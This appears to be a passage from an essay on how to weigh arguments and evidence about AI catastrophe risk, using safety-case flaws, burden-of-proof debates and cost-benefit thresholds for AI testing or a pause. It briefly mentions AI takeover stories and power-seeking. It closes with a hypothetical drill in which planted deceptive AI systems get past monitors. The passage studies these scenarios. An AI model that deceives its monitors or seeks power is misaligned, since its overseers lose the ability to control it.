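Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure and accounts for almost all of it.

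One chance in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of how often a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety argument for a particle accelerator in New York, which relied on the fact that natural collisions between particles had never destroyed the Earth. After the accelerator had run for five years, two researchers pointed out that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The risk was still tiny when they corrected the calculation, but experts had missed a real flaw in the original argument.

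The formula can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Suppose a reader thinks that an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's, if it is sound, makes catastrophe 95% likely. The reader gives it a 60% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 5% if it weren't. The total is

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59

This reader thinks the argument is probably right but should still be far from near-certainty. Another reader might accept the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's premises, but think there is a 10% chance that this approach is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is then 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.7%, more than three times the original figure. Doubts about the argument make both very high and very low estimates less extreme.

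The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate, because the argument was our best reason for any estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest using independent arguments to reduce this problem. For example, physicists argued that any tiny black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also gave a second argument that would still work if the first failed. If such black holes didn't evaporate and could quickly consume the Earth, ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

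The case for catastrophe draws on the power-seeking theorems, the evolution analogy and the takeover stories, and nearly all of these arguments need the premise that powerful AI systems will pursue their goals with very little restraint. If that premise is false, they largely fail together, so they support the case less than independent arguments would. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. But if they share a premise that has a 15% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 15%.

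### Who has to prove what?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is almost the opposite of the investor Marc Andreessen's view that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge research centres on such risks, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas to argue that the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack.

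Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching it in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the rate at about one in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

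Almost no argument about a new technology could meet this standard. If one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, the formula of Ord and colleagues puts the risk below one in ten million only if the chance of disaster when the argument fails is below one in 10,000. Nobody can show that the chance is that low for advanced AI, so the standard, strictly applied, would forbid AI development and probably much else.

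Price considers a similar objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop us doing anything by describing a big enough disaster. The reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and many of those people are leading scientists in the field. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, although some scientists of similar standing disagree.

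Andreessen's principle is about what to believe and Price's is about when to pay attention, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose someone initially gives existential catastrophe from AI a probability of one in a thousand. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise this to about 1%. Reaching 50% would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely, and reaching 95% about 19,000 times. Andreessen's principle is therefore a serious problem for someone who is nearly certain of doom, but much less of one for someone who says the risk is 1% and that this is unacceptable. It also applies to a critic who is sure the risk is below one in ten million.

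How probable a catastrophe must be to justify action depends on the action. Using the $10 million value of a life from Jones's model, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A testing programme that cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost if the risk were above

$10 billion/(0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 34,000

A pause in AI development that cost $3 trillion and also removed a tenth of the risk would be justified only if the risk were at least about 0.9%. If it removed only a hundredth, the risk would have to be at least about 9%. If a pause by careful companies let careless ones take the lead, it might increase the risk, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it. The superforecasters and Carlsmith could therefore agree on the testing programme but disagree about the pause.

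Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to act, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared for serious harm. The dilemma is worse for loss of control than for fraud or cyberattacks, because conclusive evidence might come only when it is too late to act on it.

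Uuk and colleagues think weak evidence of a possibly irreversible danger is a reason to pay for better evidence, not for dismissal or short-term alarm. Governments and companies can decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. For example, a company might promise to stop its agents from changing their own permissions if planted deceptive systems got past its monitors in more than one drill in twenty. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both support this rule, but they would first have to agree that the drills were realistic.
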